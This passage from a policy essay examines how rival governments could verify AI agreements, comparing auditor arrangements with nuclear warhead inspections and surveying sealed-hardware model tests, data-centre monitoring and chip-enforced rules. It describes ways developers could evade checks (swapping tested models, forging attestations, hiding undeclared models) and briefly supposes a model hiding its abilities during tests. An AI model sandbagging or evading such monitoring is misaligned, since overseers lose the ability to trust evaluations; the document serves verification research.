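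The estimates don't account for how long a leak takes. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks and others for years. If researchers had to stay for two years before leaving, some of what they remembered would be out of date, or others would have discovered it independently. Fixed tours of duty might provide some of the benefit of algorithmic security without confining anyone indefinitely.

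### The price of keeping people in

A campus that had to withstand attacks by a major power would be an unpleasant place to work. The strongest attack that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider is comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They expect that companies defending against attacks near this level would need isolated buildings shielded against stray electronic signals, government vetting of staff, and restrictions on researchers' travel and communications. Companies might need government help with some of this. The AI Futures Project gives only a "maybe" on whether even algorithmic security could protect methods from the most capable states.

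Protecting methods also conflicts with auditing them. The RAND report's central recommendation is compartmentalisation, dividing up information so that few people know the whole of anything important. But an auditor who has to judge whether a training method makes a model honest needs to see the code, the data and the test results together. The auditors would then be among the few people on the campus who understood the complete method, which would make them among the best targets for a spy agency to bribe. Splitting the work between auditors would make each of them less valuable to a spy, but they might all miss a danger that arises from how the parts combine.

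Adding auditors raises the risk of a leak. Suppose each auditor had a 1% chance of passing on a given method in a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one did so would be about 18% with 20 auditors and about 87% with 200. The real chances are unknown, but a campus that admitted enough auditors to examine every safety case properly would have trouble keeping its secrets.

### The case for leaving the campus open

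The AI Futures Project objects to its own middle options mainly because too few people would look for mistakes. Everyone outside the boundary would have to hope that the researchers and auditors inside had spotted every false assumption in a safety case.

Small teams are also easier to fool. A company might disguise a forbidden training run as a permitted one, or start a run that was only arguably legal. On a sealed campus, it would have to get past a few overworked government auditors, whose habits it could learn. Hiding the run would be harder if the logs were public, because thousands of strangers could check them and the company wouldn't know what they would look for.

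The third objection is that a sealed campus could reward secret advances. A company that developed neuralese, which makes a model's reasoning unreadable, could hope to keep the advantage to itself, so it would have a reason to persuade the auditors that the technique was less dangerous than it sounded.

This last objection is weaker than the other two. One commenter on *AI 2040* argues that openness would not remove the incentive either, because a company still benefits from being the first to use a technique. And if nearly half of all progress leaked under filtered transparency, companies could not count on keeping their discoveries for long, so the leaks that help covert projects would also weaken the race between companies. Algorithmic security would preserve the reward much better, since a company could use a new method for years while its competitors saw only the finished models.

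### The case for closing it

Leading companies and much of the US executive branch would probably oppose total research transparency, as the AI Futures Project concedes. Filtered transparency would at least keep companies' methods from the public and, for a while, from competitors.

Redacting the auditors' report would do much less to reassure Washington, because Chinese auditors would still read American code and could describe it when they got home. Redaction would hide a method from a university in Brazil but not from Beijing, which is much better placed to build a large covert project. American auditors in Chinese companies would pose the same problem for Beijing. Only algorithmic security addresses the fear that a rival government will learn the methods, because it prevents the auditors from telling their own government what they know.

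Filtered transparency makes more sense as a defence against people who have no spies on the campus. A commenter on *AI 2040* worries that newly published techniques could make existing open-weight models, which anyone can download, dangerously capable. Keeping the techniques out of public reports may be one of the few ways to limit that danger. Small groups would then have to wait for a method to spread by word of mouth, which might take months or years.

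A government that starts with a closed campus can also open it later. Another commenter on *AI 2040* argues that plans should be easy to amend because the right policy is so uncertain, and that publication cannot be undone. The two governments could begin with heavy redactions and relax them if regulators made bad decisions for lack of outside advice. Being able to relax them later seems a good reason to start closed, though this option loses value as departing researchers gradually release the secrets anyway.

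Confidentiality might even improve some safety research. If all research is public, a company that tests its own model for deceit may choose tests that are unlikely to embarrass it. Under filtered transparency, only the auditors and perhaps some other companies would see a bad result. The auditors would still have to insist on difficult tests, because a company might also avoid them for fear of losing approval.

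One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement of *AI 2040* doubts that a government that expected superintelligence would leave it in private hands, and thinks nationalisation may be a more likely response than Plan A. A state laboratory could impose vetting and confinement more easily than a company whose researchers can resign and join a competitor. But it would have fewer competitors nearby to notice its mistakes, so the small number of auditors would be a more serious weakness.

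### Auditors who answer to rival governments

Auditors appointed by Washington and Beijing would each work for one side, so they would not be neutral evaluators. The arrangement relies on their opposing interests, as a vote count does when rival political parties send observers to watch it.

This should work fairly well for questions of fact. Chinese auditors would have a strong incentive to report an American training run that was missing from the logs. The American auditors could inspect the same chips and records, so a false accusation would be hard to sustain. Each government could rely on its own auditors to check the claims made by the other's.

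Auditors' opposing interests could distort safety findings. An auditor might exaggerate a danger to hold back a rival's best model, while the rival's auditor might play it down to help the model win approval. Some evidence would reduce the disagreement, such as results from a test that both teams had agreed on before they saw the model. But the hardest cases involve new techniques, which have no agreed test.

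Opposing interests also offer no protection when neither government cares about a problem. The AI Futures Project imagines American companies training a shared political bias into their models. The American auditors might be too busy to notice, or might not mind because their government shared the bias, and the Chinese auditors might be equally busy or indifferent. A commenter on *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues more broadly that the powers carrying out a plan can always agree on a version that concentrates more power in their hands. Auditors from other countries might object, but including them would let more people learn the secrets.

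The rule that both teams must approve a report becomes a problem when they disagree. Suppose the Chinese auditors conclude that an American model hides some of its abilities during tests, while the American auditors think the tests are faulty. The Americans want to cut the draft report's detailed description of the tests because they say it would reveal how the company trains its models, and they may well be right. The Chinese refuse to sign without the description because their accusation would then look baseless. If neither side gives way, nothing is published, and the AI Futures Project does not explain how to break the deadlock.

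Under filtered transparency, the Chinese and American auditors could still go home and brief their governments. The governments could then argue about the evidence, although the public and every other country would know nothing of the dispute. Under algorithmic security, the auditors could not explain themselves even to their own leaders, so the governments would have to decide in advance what would happen if the two teams disagreed. If disagreement stopped the project, each team would hold a veto that its own government could not supervise. If the project could continue despite disagreement, either government could find out that its auditors had objected to a model and its rival had trained it anyway, but never learn what the objections were.

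The governments could reduce this problem by letting each team send out a one-word verdict ("approve", "refuse" or "undecided") without the other's consent. A single word could not contain a training method, and neither side could suppress the other's objection. But if one team sent only "refuse", the other government could not tell whether the objection was honest or tactical.

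## Warhead inspections that show only yes or no

An auditor's one-word verdict can be trusted only if the auditor is honest. Since the 1990s, nuclear powers have tried to get such verdicts from machines instead. The machine measures a sealed container that may hold part of a nuclear weapon, then shows the inspector a green or a red light. All its other readings stay behind an information barrier, a set of shields, circuits and procedures that lets out only the agreed result.

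Inspectors cannot measure the container themselves, because the radiation from a weapon reveals much about its design. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers to help other countries make such weapons, so they cannot show design information to international inspectors.

### Plutonium behind an information barrier

The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check civil nuclear plants, launched the Trilateral Initiative in 1996 so that the agency could monitor plutonium from dismantled weapons and keep it out of new ones. Thomas Shea, who ran the IAEA's office for the initiative, warned in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* (2001) that monitoring could be delayed by decades if inspectors had to wait until the two countries had converted the plutonium into a form that revealed no secrets.

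In *The Trilateral Initiative*, Shea describes four levels of ambition that the parties considered. They could inspect only unclassified material, accept classified material without trying to prove that it came from a warhead, confirm that each item was a warhead or a particular part of one, or follow warheads from the moment they left their missiles. The parties chose the second level. A green light would therefore mean that a container held enough weapons-grade plutonium, but not that it held a warhead.

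The parties reviewed every available method of measuring plutonium and found that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. They settled on three yes-or-no questions. Is there plutonium in the container? Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as it is in weapons? Is there more plutonium than an agreed minimum? *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) calls these properties attributes.

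Plutonium gives off gamma rays of known energies, so a gamma-ray detector could confirm its presence and measure the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. A neutron counter helped determine the mass, because plutonium-240 atoms split spontaneously and release neutrons in bursts. If the bursts indicated 150 grams of plutonium-240 and the ratio was 0.07, the container would hold about 2.1 kilograms of plutonium-239, or roughly 2.3 kilograms of plutonium in all. If the required minimum were 2 kilograms, the inspector would see three green lights but none of the measurements.

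Both sides had to fix the thresholds in advance, because a series of yes-or-no answers can reveal the measurement itself. If an inspector knew only that a component held less than 8 kilograms and could change the mass threshold before each measurement, ten answers, each halving the remaining range, would give the mass to within 8 grams. In the Trilateral design, the operator could only press a few switches to select the type of measurement.

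The machine's computers also had no hard drives, and their software sat on chips that nobody could rewrite. Secret readings stayed in memory that lost its contents when the power went off. A separate circuit, the security watchdog, cut the power if anyone opened the machine during a secret measurement.

### The double trust problem

The host, the country under inspection, has to be sure that the machine leaks no secrets, and the inspector has to be sure that the green light is correct. Specialists call the host's check certification and the inspector's check authentication (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*). Each check makes the other harder. If the inspector brings the machine, it might contain a hidden transmitter, and if the host keeps it between visits, the host could rig the lights.

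The Trilateral parties gave the host the advantage. Each country would build the machines for its own sites and certify that they could not be used for espionage. The IAEA was left with the harder task of authenticating the machines, which Shea still called its most challenging task in 2001, after five years of work.

American, Russian and IAEA experts wrote the machine's specifications together, so each side knew what it should contain and could look for anything extra. Simple hardware and software made extras easier to find. The machine also had an open mode, in which it displayed all its readings, so inspectors could test it on unclassified plutonium of known mass and composition. The computer that took the measurements received no signal about which mode was on, so a host would have had trouble programming it to give true results only in open mode.

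American laboratories built two prototypes and showed the second to Russian experts. *Results of Gamma-Ray Measurements from a Recent Demonstration for Russian Technical Experts* gives the purpose as confirming attributes of a classified plutonium item without releasing sensitive information. *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration* records that the visitors chose a sample for a second measurement, saw the watchdog shut the machine down, and then examined the equipment up close.

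A Russian weapons institute in Sarov built the final machine with American funding and demonstrated it over three days in June 2009. Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, in *AVNG System Demonstration*, report that it showed the correct lights every time. A 3.5-kilogram sample of weapons-grade plutonium passed all three tests. A one-kilogram sample with a ratio of 0.25 passed only the test for the presence of plutonium, and a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium failed all three. The operators then disguised an unclassified container as a classified one, and the machine measured it in secure mode. When they opened a door during a secure measurement, the machine shut down.

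The American observers watched all this on video from a conference room outside the secure area and gave instructions by telephone. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to smile and wave at particular moments, sent in objects such as an airline baggage tag to appear on camera, and chose which sample to measure next. Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, in *AVNG Authentication Features*, think these steps added to the observers' confidence but accept that no set of precautions can produce certainty. The video checks were good evidence that the Americans were watching the real machine, but they could not rule out a hidden change inside one of its chips.

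Random selection is a better defence against rigged parts. A paper in the Institute of Nuclear Materials Management's conference volume *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014) describes how it could work. The host supplies ten identical circuits, and the inspector picks one for the machine and takes the other nine apart. A host that rigs one circuit has a 10% chance of getting it into the machine. If it rigs two or more, the inspector will take apart at least one of them.

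This works only if dissection reveals the tampering. Researchers had by then shown that changing the chemical treatment of a chip's transistors could sabotage it, and nobody could reliably detect such a change. The inspector also can't open the circuit used in the inspection, because it has handled secret data. A circuit designed to misbehave only during a real inspection might therefore escape every check.

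Secrecy also makes accidental faults harder to deal with. Langner and colleagues write that the American prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the machine gave no information about what had gone wrong. They suggested displaying error codes that only the host could see. This would help with repairs, but the inspector would still have to take the host's word that a fault was accidental.

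### Why no device entered routine use

The Trilateral Initiative ended for political reasons before anyone had settled the technical questions. By November 2001, Russia and the United States had almost agreed on a model treaty with the IAEA. But a separate plutonium agreement had drawn attention away, and the Bush and Putin administrations had less interest in the project than their predecessors. They closed it in 2002, deciding to "call it a success, and walk away", as Shea put it.

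The joint working group concluded in its final report that no technical problem would prevent the IAEA from starting work. That conclusion seems optimistic, since Shea had called authentication unfinished only a year earlier and the Russian machine did not run as a complete system until 2009. Even then, the demonstration used specially made samples, not parts of weapons.

Routine inspections would also have needed many measurements. The working group treated a loss of about 1% of the monitored plutonium as strategically important. If 1% of the containers in a large store were fakes, an inspector would have to test about 300 at random for a 95% chance of including one. The designers therefore considered simpler, less precise instruments that could screen more containers.

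In 2007, Britain and Norway began what Hoibraten (2011) calls the first collaboration on verifying warhead dismantlement between a country with nuclear weapons and one without. They developed a new information barrier, which Mykkeltveit (2012) describes as a robust, simple and relatively cheap device for identifying radioactive sources in sealed containers. The rest of their work was on managed access, in which the host may shield sensitive objects from visitors as long as it shows compliance in another way.

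The UK and Norway rehearsed inspections of one imaginary warhead. In December 2008, according to the UK government, teams playing the host and the inspectors negotiated what the inspectors could see, and toured the buildings. In June 2009, the inspectors returned to monitor the dismantling. The UK-Norway Initiative (2016) reported that the work had made concrete progress without transferring any information that could help a country build a weapon.

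However, Britain and Norway are allies, and neither had much reason to cheat in an exercise. According to the paper in the INMM volume, their work shows that strong information barriers are possible, but probably no electronic barrier would convince a truly sceptical government. No treaty required one, either. American and Russian agreements limited deployed strategic weapons, which inspectors could count by looking at missile silos, submarines and bombers. A government would need a warhead-measuring machine only if it agreed to limits on stored warheads or to inspections of the dismantling of warheads.

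### Comparing warheads without recording them

The Trilateral method has a weakness that better hardware would not fix. A host that knows the thresholds knows how much material it can hide. If a component contained 4 kilograms of plutonium, the host could keep back 1.9 kilograms and still pass a 2-kilogram test. An inspector could catch this by comparing every item with a genuine warhead, known as a template, but this normally requires a detailed and highly classified radiation image of the template.

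Glaser and colleagues found a way to make the comparison without recording that image. They presented an early version in 2012 and a different one in *Nature* in 2014. Their idea comes from zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The cryptographers Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff introduced the concept in the 1980s (Philippe, Barak and Glaser, 2015).

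In the 2014 version, the host sends a beam of neutrons through a warhead and onto a detector. Suppose a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to register 300 counts, and this number is secret. Before the inspection, the host secretly exposes the detector to neutrons until it holds 700 counts. After the measurement, it reads 1,000. Both sides agreed on that total beforehand, so the inspector learns nothing about the 300. If the host presents a fake that gives only 250 counts, the detector reads 950.

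A dishonest host could preload 750 counts to make the fake read 1,000. To prevent this, the inspector insists on a second object, a reference warhead that both sides accept as genuine. The host has to prepare two detectors, and the inspector decides at the last moment which one to use with which object. If the host has preloaded one with 700 counts and the other with 750, the results are:

| Inspector's choice | Reading for the reference warhead | Reading for the fake |
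|---|---|---|
| The pairing the host wanted | 300 + 700 = 1,000 | 250 + 750 = 1,000 |
| The opposite pairing | 300 + 750 = 1,050 | 250 + 700 = 950 |

The host's cheating goes undetected half the time. If the host prepares new detectors for each round and the inspector chooses at random again, the chance of it going undetected through five rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3%. Preloading both detectors with 700 would not help the host, because the detector used on the fake would then read 950 whichever one the inspector chose.

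Real neutron counts vary by chance. A count that averages 1,000 typically varies by about 32, the square root of 1,000, so a single reading of 950 would be weak evidence of a fake. Measuring for 100 times as long would reveal the fake, because the total for a genuine warhead would be 100,000, give or take about 316, and the fake would fall short by 5,000.

The preload must also vary randomly. If the host added exactly 700 counts every time, only the 300 from the warhead would vary, and readings would typically differ from the average by about 17 instead of 32. An inspector who saw enough readings could infer the secret number from that spread. Preloading with neutrons avoids this, because random counts averaging 700 and 300 have a total that varies just like a single count averaging 1,000.

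The method also keeps electronics out of the most sensitive step. The detectors are tubes of gel filled with tiny droplets, and a fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. If the objects match, the bubbles reveal no secrets, so the inspector can examine the tubes afterwards. The host cannot allow such an examination with an electronic information barrier.

### A test with metal cubes

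Sébastien Philippe and colleagues at Princeton tested the comparison in 2016, using two-inch cubes of steel and aluminium in place of warheads. They arranged the cubes in a pattern, covered them and placed seven bubble detectors in a row behind them. They had preloaded the detectors so that this pattern would bring each total to about 1,200 bubbles over ten exposures. They then tested an identical pattern and four altered ones.

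The identical pattern gave totals that differed from 1,200 only as much as chance would predict. Three of the altered patterns were clearly detected: one with the two sides swapped, one with an extra steel cube and one with a steel cube missing. A genuine item would deviate that much less than once in 10¹⁵ tests. The fourth, which had an aluminium cube in place of a steel one, was borderline, since a genuine item would deviate as much 1.3% of the time. An inspector who rejected results with a probability below 5% would catch it, but one who used a 1% limit would accept it.

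The team also calculated the host's chance of cheating undetected in an inspection of ten objects. Suppose the host presents a genuine reference and nine fakes, with one honest preload and nine false ones. The honest preload has a 1 in 10 chance of being paired with the reference, in which case everything matches. Otherwise there is a mismatch, which the test might miss 10% of the time. The host's chance of escaping detection is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 19%, and a second independent round would reduce it to under 4%.

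These results support the physics of the method more than its use in an inspection. The team used one beam energy and no nuclear material, and viewed the objects from only one side. All the preloads were honestly made for the reference pattern, so the experiment did not test the inspector's random choice against a cheating host.

### The need for a genuine reference

The method proves only that the objects are alike. Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues (2015), in *Report on a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Tabletop Exercise*, point out that if every container were empty, they would all match. Their panel, which met at Sandia National Laboratories, an American weapons laboratory, saw no way to avoid needing a reference warhead authenticated by other means. The method's inventors suggest taking one from a deployed missile. The panel thought choosing several at random from a large missile field would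 be more convincing, since a country is unlikely to have put fakes on many missiles. The inspector would then have to make sure nobody swapped the reference between inspections.

The panel also worried that mistakes could reveal secrets. If the neutron beam failed to switch on, the detector would show the 700 preloaded counts, and the inspector could subtract them from 1,000 to get the secret count. A slightly misplaced warhead would leave faint outlines of its parts across the detectors. One remedy would be to mix up the tubes before counting the bubbles, so that the inspector could see that some totals were wrong but not where. Testing the equipment also risks revealing secrets, because an inspector will want to see it reject a fake, and the rejection reveals part of the secret image.

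The panel did like the inspector's last-minute choice and thought it could be useful even with other kinds of detector. Princeton University (2016) still listed obtaining and confirming a reference warhead, and safely firing neutrons at real weapons, among the unsolved problems.

Approving a new AI model would be harder in this respect, because there is no agreed template of a safe model. Two governments could use a digital fingerprint to check that a model in use is the one they approved, and this would be more exact than any check with a neutron beam. But a new frontier model is supposed to differ from earlier ones, so a mismatch would not show that it was dangerous. The governments could instead agree on attributes, such as a maximum score on a test of dangerous knowledge. They would then have the same problem as the Trilateral Initiative, since a developer that knew the threshold would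 know how much it could hide.

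## Testing a model inside sealed hardware

A computer can test an AI model and release only an agreed result, as the machines that measured plutonium did. The developer's weights and the evaluator's secret questions go into a sealed machine, and only a score comes out.

Suppose an American company wants to release a model, and the Chinese government will approve the release if the model correctly answers fewer than 50 of 1,000 questions about making biological weapons. The company will not hand over the weights, and the Chinese evaluators will not show the company the questions.

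### Running a secret test on a secret model

The company starts by publishing a hash of the model, the digital fingerprint mentioned earlier. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code (64 characters for the widely used SHA-256). The same file always gives the same code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the file. Publishing the hash therefore commits the company to the model's weights without revealing anything about them to China. If the company later loads a weaker model for the test, that model's hash will not match the published one.

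To get round this, the company would need a harmless model and a dangerous one with the same hash. Finding two such files by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, or roughly ten trillion years at a billion billion attempts a second.

The evaluators also publish a hash of their questions, so they cannot swap in different ones later. They have to be more careful than the company, because a hash does not hide a file whose contents can be guessed. If the file contained one short question, the company could hash likely questions until one matched. The evaluators can prevent this by adding a long random number to the file before hashing it.

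The company has to commit to the model's system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives it, as well as to its weights. The prompt affects how the model behaves, so a company could otherwise test a model with strict instructions and release it with lax ones. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which the machine signs a hash of the weights and a hash of each private input, including the system prompt. If the company has published its own hash of the prompt, a regulator can check that the two hashes match without reading the prompt.

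The model and the questions then go into a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps data hidden even from the machine's owner. Chip companies call this confidential computing. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working version of such a test. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Both sides examine the published software that will control the machine.
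2. The machine starts this software in its protected area and creates two keys. Anyone may use one to lock a file, but only the other, which never leaves the protected area, can unlock it.
3. The processor signs a statement that contains the locking key and a hash of the software it has started. This is called attestation. Each side checks that the hash matches the software it examined and that the signature is the chip maker's.
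4. The company locks its model, the evaluators lock their questions, and both send them in.
5. The machine unlocks the files, hashes them, puts the questions to the model and calculates one overall score.
6. The machine signs a second statement, which ties the score to the hashes of the model and the test, and sends it to a public log.

China learns that the model with a particular hash got, say, 31 answers right. The company learns the same and never sees the questions.

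A dishonest evaluator could try to write a test whose score leaks part of the model's weights. But a score between 0 and 1,000 holds only about 10 bits of information, so leaking a 50-kilobyte description of the model's design would take 40,000 tests, and leaking a trillion one-byte weights would take 800 billion. If the machine reported only "pass" or "fail", it would take ten times as many. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the control software could also let tests query the model but not read individual weights.

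Schnabl and colleagues tried their system on a small version of Meta's Llama 3.1, with eight billion weights, using 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The system worked, but the sealed machine produced only 1.84 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip. At those speeds, a thousand answers of 200 tokens each would take about 30 hours on the sealed machine and 17 minutes on the chip. Each token also cost about 48 times as much on the sealed machine. Most of the extra cost came from using general-purpose processors, and the researchers expect that AI chips with the same protection could reduce the cost to about five times that of an ordinary chip.

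The model had to be compressed to fit into the protected memory. On a test of general knowledge, the compressed model got 51.4% of the answers right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed one. Compression probably explains much of the difference. In a test for dangerous knowledge, a score that is too low is worse than one that is too high, because it could let a model pass that ought to fail.

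### Linking the tested model to the one in use

The score is of little use if the company then serves customers a different model. Schnabl and colleagues deal with this by running the released model in protected hardware as well. Before accepting questions, the machine hashes the model and looks for a matching entry in the public log. If it finds none, it stops. Otherwise, it signs each reply with the model's hash and test score, so any customer can check that the reply came from a model that passed.

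If the released model must match the tested one exactly, developers can't fix anything after the test. Scher and Thiergart note that developers often change a model between outside testing and release, and any change, however harmless, produces a new hash. They suggest secure version records, which could show that the released model is the tested one with only a few changes. But a little extra training can change a model's behaviour a lot, so most changes to the weights would probably require a new test.

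A simpler check is to question the released model through its public interface. The company's servers would see the questions, so the evaluators would need a fresh set each time. If the model scored 3.1% in the sealed test, chance alone could easily move its score on 1,000 new questions of similar difficulty by 1.5 percentage points in either direction. A score of 12% would therefore be strong evidence that the company had switched models, while 3.5% would be reassuring but wouldn't prove that the models were the same.

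None of these checks would reveal that the company had weakened the model before committing to it. To rule that out, Scher and Thiergart suggest re-running parts of the declared training and comparing the resulting weights with those in use. The company could still have a stronger model that it never declared. Intelligence agencies might notice the economic or military effects of such a model, but Scher and Thiergart think they could easily miss one that a state used only for cyber operations or AI research.

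### When the owner of the machine is a state

Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on this kind of hardware. Baker and colleagues report that some of the people who defeated leading companies' chip protections worked alone on small budgets.

Businesses can often accept this risk, because a cloud company that spied on its customers could lose them and face lawsuits. But a state that owns the machine has specialist laboratories and years to work, and it may be able to order the chip's manufacturer to help. If it extracted the processor's secret signing key, it could forge a statement that any model had received any score. It might also be able to read whatever the other side had loaded.

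The location of the machine therefore matters a great deal, because the host country might abuse its access and the other country might never find out. The US government might copy China's questions and forge a pass if the machine is in an American building, and China might copy the weights if it is in a Chinese one.

The choice of chip causes a similar problem, because everyone who relies on an attestation has to trust the chip's maker. China would have to trust a signature from an American company such as Nvidia, or the United States would have to trust one from a Chinese company such as Huawei. Schnabl and colleagues point out that the two sides could run the same test on several kinds of hardware, but that this makes secrets less safe. If an attacker has a 10% chance of breaking an American machine and, independently, a 10% chance of breaking a Chinese one, the chance of forging a score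 that both confirm is only 1%, because the attacker has to break both. But the chance of stealing the model rises from 10% to 19%, because breaking either machine is enough. A company that worried mainly about theft of its weights would therefore prefer a single machine, even though the score would be easier to forge.

Guards could replace some of this trust in chips. Baker and colleagues describe a small data centre that both sides would guard. The evaluator's country supplies and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The developer's country controls the rooms around them. It watches every cable, blocks radio signals, supervises the operators and checks that nobody leaves with a storage device. Neither side has to trust a chip maker's signature, although the evaluators still need a hash to confirm that they received the right model.

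A shared data centre also allows more thorough testing. According to Scher and Thiergart, an effective evaluation may require training the model further or examining its internal workings, and both are hard to specify in a program that the two sides approve in advance. But the people who do this work will learn more about the model than its score.

### Six layers of checks

A test covers only the models and chips that a country declares. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks: checking that declared work follows the rules, and checking that no large-scale work goes undeclared. They propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle do both tasks on its own, so that anyone cheating would have to evade all six.

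| Layer | How it works | Technology that both sides must trust | What the rival learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The chips record and sign what they run | The AI chips themselves | Results of agreed checks |
| Network taps | Devices copy data passing between chips, and analysts compare it with the declared work | The taps and the computers that analyse the data | Results of agreed checks |
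| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices help show whether declared work accounts for all the chips' activity | The sensors and a separate group of computers | Results of agreed checks |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations | None | What staff report |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff | None | What staff say, including by accident |
| National intelligence | Each state spies on the other | None | Whatever its spies find |

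The AI chips themselves would give inspectors the most precise information, but the country under inspection owns those chips and may have made them. With taps and sensors, inspectors wouldn't need to trust the country's AI chips, and engineers could design these devices for security instead of speed. But inspectors could then only infer what the chips are doing from the outside, so they might miss a small amount of hidden work.

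The last three layers are the only ones that need no trusted technology, and governments could start using them soonest. They are strong because large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. But a government could give forbidden work to a small, carefully chosen group, and AI systems may reduce the number of people needed.

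Whistleblowers and interviews are better suited to finding hidden projects than to measuring a model's abilities. An engineer could tell an inspector that her company had tested one model and released another, but she could not show that the released model would fail a test of biological knowledge unless someone had already run that test.

### Releasing only hashes

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to monitor a data centre without any processor that both sides trust. A device sits on every cable between the data centre and the outside world. The verifier, the country doing the checking, supplies a processor that hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes back to that country.

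The operator will worry that the verifier's processor, which sees the traffic itself, will send out something besides the hashes. An optical splitter, which divides a beam of light and contains no electronics, gives the operator a copy of the outgoing signal. The operator calculates the same hashes on its own computer and compares them. The signal also passes through a device that the operator controls, which sends the hashes out on its own schedule so that the verifier's processor cannot hide a message in their timing. A second splitter lets the verifier check that the operator has not changed the hashes. Each side trusts only its own electronics and the physics of light, so this part of the design avoids the double trust problem of the warhead machines.

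The operator has to keep the original data, and in an audit the verifier may pick any hash and ask for the data behind it. The data goes to a sealed facility, where computers repeat the calculation and check that it was allowed. The operator cannot invent an innocent record, because it would not match the hash that the verifier already holds. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that if 0.1% of the records were false, 3,200 random checks would have a 96% chance of finding at least one, however much traffic the data centre handled.

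The sealed facility could also be used to check whether the model in use is the one that was tested. An auditor could pick a customer's question at random, put it to the approved model in the facility, and compare the reply with the one the customer received. The data centre's own chips would need no special protection.

The rival would learn the audit results and, from the number and timing of the hashes, roughly how busy the data centre was. It would not see the customers' questions, the replies or the weights.

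Nobody had tested the complete design when the researchers published it in June 2026, though they thought a small team could build a demonstration in a few months. The design is meant to stop the results of forbidden work from leaving, but it cannot stop the work itself. It also relies on guards to make sure that the monitored cables are the only way out. Some information could still leave unnoticed in ordinary-looking traffic, which the researchers regard as the main unsolved problem.

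The design also relies on the sealed facility, which brings together the weights, customers' data and the verifier's tests. This again raises the problem of finding computers both sides trust, though guarding one small facility is much easier than securing every chip in a large data centre.

### Rules built into the hardware

*Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes hardware that would enforce an agreement as well as check compliance with it. Ammann and other researchers call the idea flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. A secure processor would monitor the data going into and out of an AI chip, and could block work that broke the rules. In one version, the processor and the chip share a tamper-proof case, and the chip permanently stops working if anyone breaks in.

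The two governments could agree that a training run must stop at a certain size until the model passes a test. The chips would enforce this by blocking further training until then. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests that the devices could test the model at regular intervals during training without revealing the weights to the evaluator or the questions to the developer.

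The rival might learn very little, because each device can enforce the rules itself without reporting what the chip is doing. Regular test scores would reveal more. If China received a score every week, it could track how fast an American model was improving and perhaps estimate when the next one would be ready. The devices could instead report only whether the model had crossed an agreed limit.

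Enforcing an agreement through chips would give whoever controls the rules a great deal of power. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse propose that a quorum of the parties must approve any change. In an agreement between two countries, the quorum would have to be both, since otherwise either could rewrite the rules alone. But then either could also refuse to relax a rule that has become pointless, or to fix a fault that is disrupting the other's data centres. A hidden way to disable a rival's chips would also be a powerful weapon, and Baker and colleagues warn that adversaries could abuse such controls.

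Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse want the design to be public so that anyone can look for such tricks. This would help, but it would not show that the factory built the device as designed. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, cited by Cankaya and colleagues, reviewed ways to check chip manufacturing and concluded that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary.

### How ready the hardware is

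In a November 2024 report for MIRI, Scher and Thiergart thought researchers had nearly solved secure testing in theory, at least for basic tests. They were much less sure about the available chips. Their estimates of development times are below, with the completion dates those estimates would give if work had begun immediately.

| Mechanism | Estimate | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| Proof that the trained, tested and released models are the same | 1–4 years | Late 2025 to late 2028 |
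| A FlexHEG device beside an existing chip | Less than 2 years | Before the end of 2026 |
| FlexHEG built into new AI chips | 3–5 years | Late 2027 to late 2029 |

These dates are probably optimistic, because the estimates cover how long the work would take but not how much of it anyone would fund. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants for FlexHEG research in 2024, which is very little for a device that has to withstand a major power. In July 2025, they still expected that states could get around all the chip-based and device-based layers until there was substantial further research, and they gave no dates.

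In 2024, Nvidia's confidential computing worked on only one H100 at a time, according to Scher and Thiergart. Schnabl and colleagues reported a similar limit in mid-2025. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion one-byte weights needs at least 13 of them. The limit came from particular products, not from the method itself, so newer chips may well have removed it by late 2026.

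Commercial use has advanced. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in protected hardware and publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved. The paper concludes that running language models this way is becoming practical. The UK AI Security Institute has also used confidential computing in a pilot evaluation with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

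Repeating a calculation exactly has become easier too. AI chips often give slightly different results when they run the same model twice, which makes it harder for an auditor to recognise a false record. Cankaya and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek released software in April 2026 that removes these differences in a large commercial model, apparently with little loss of speed.

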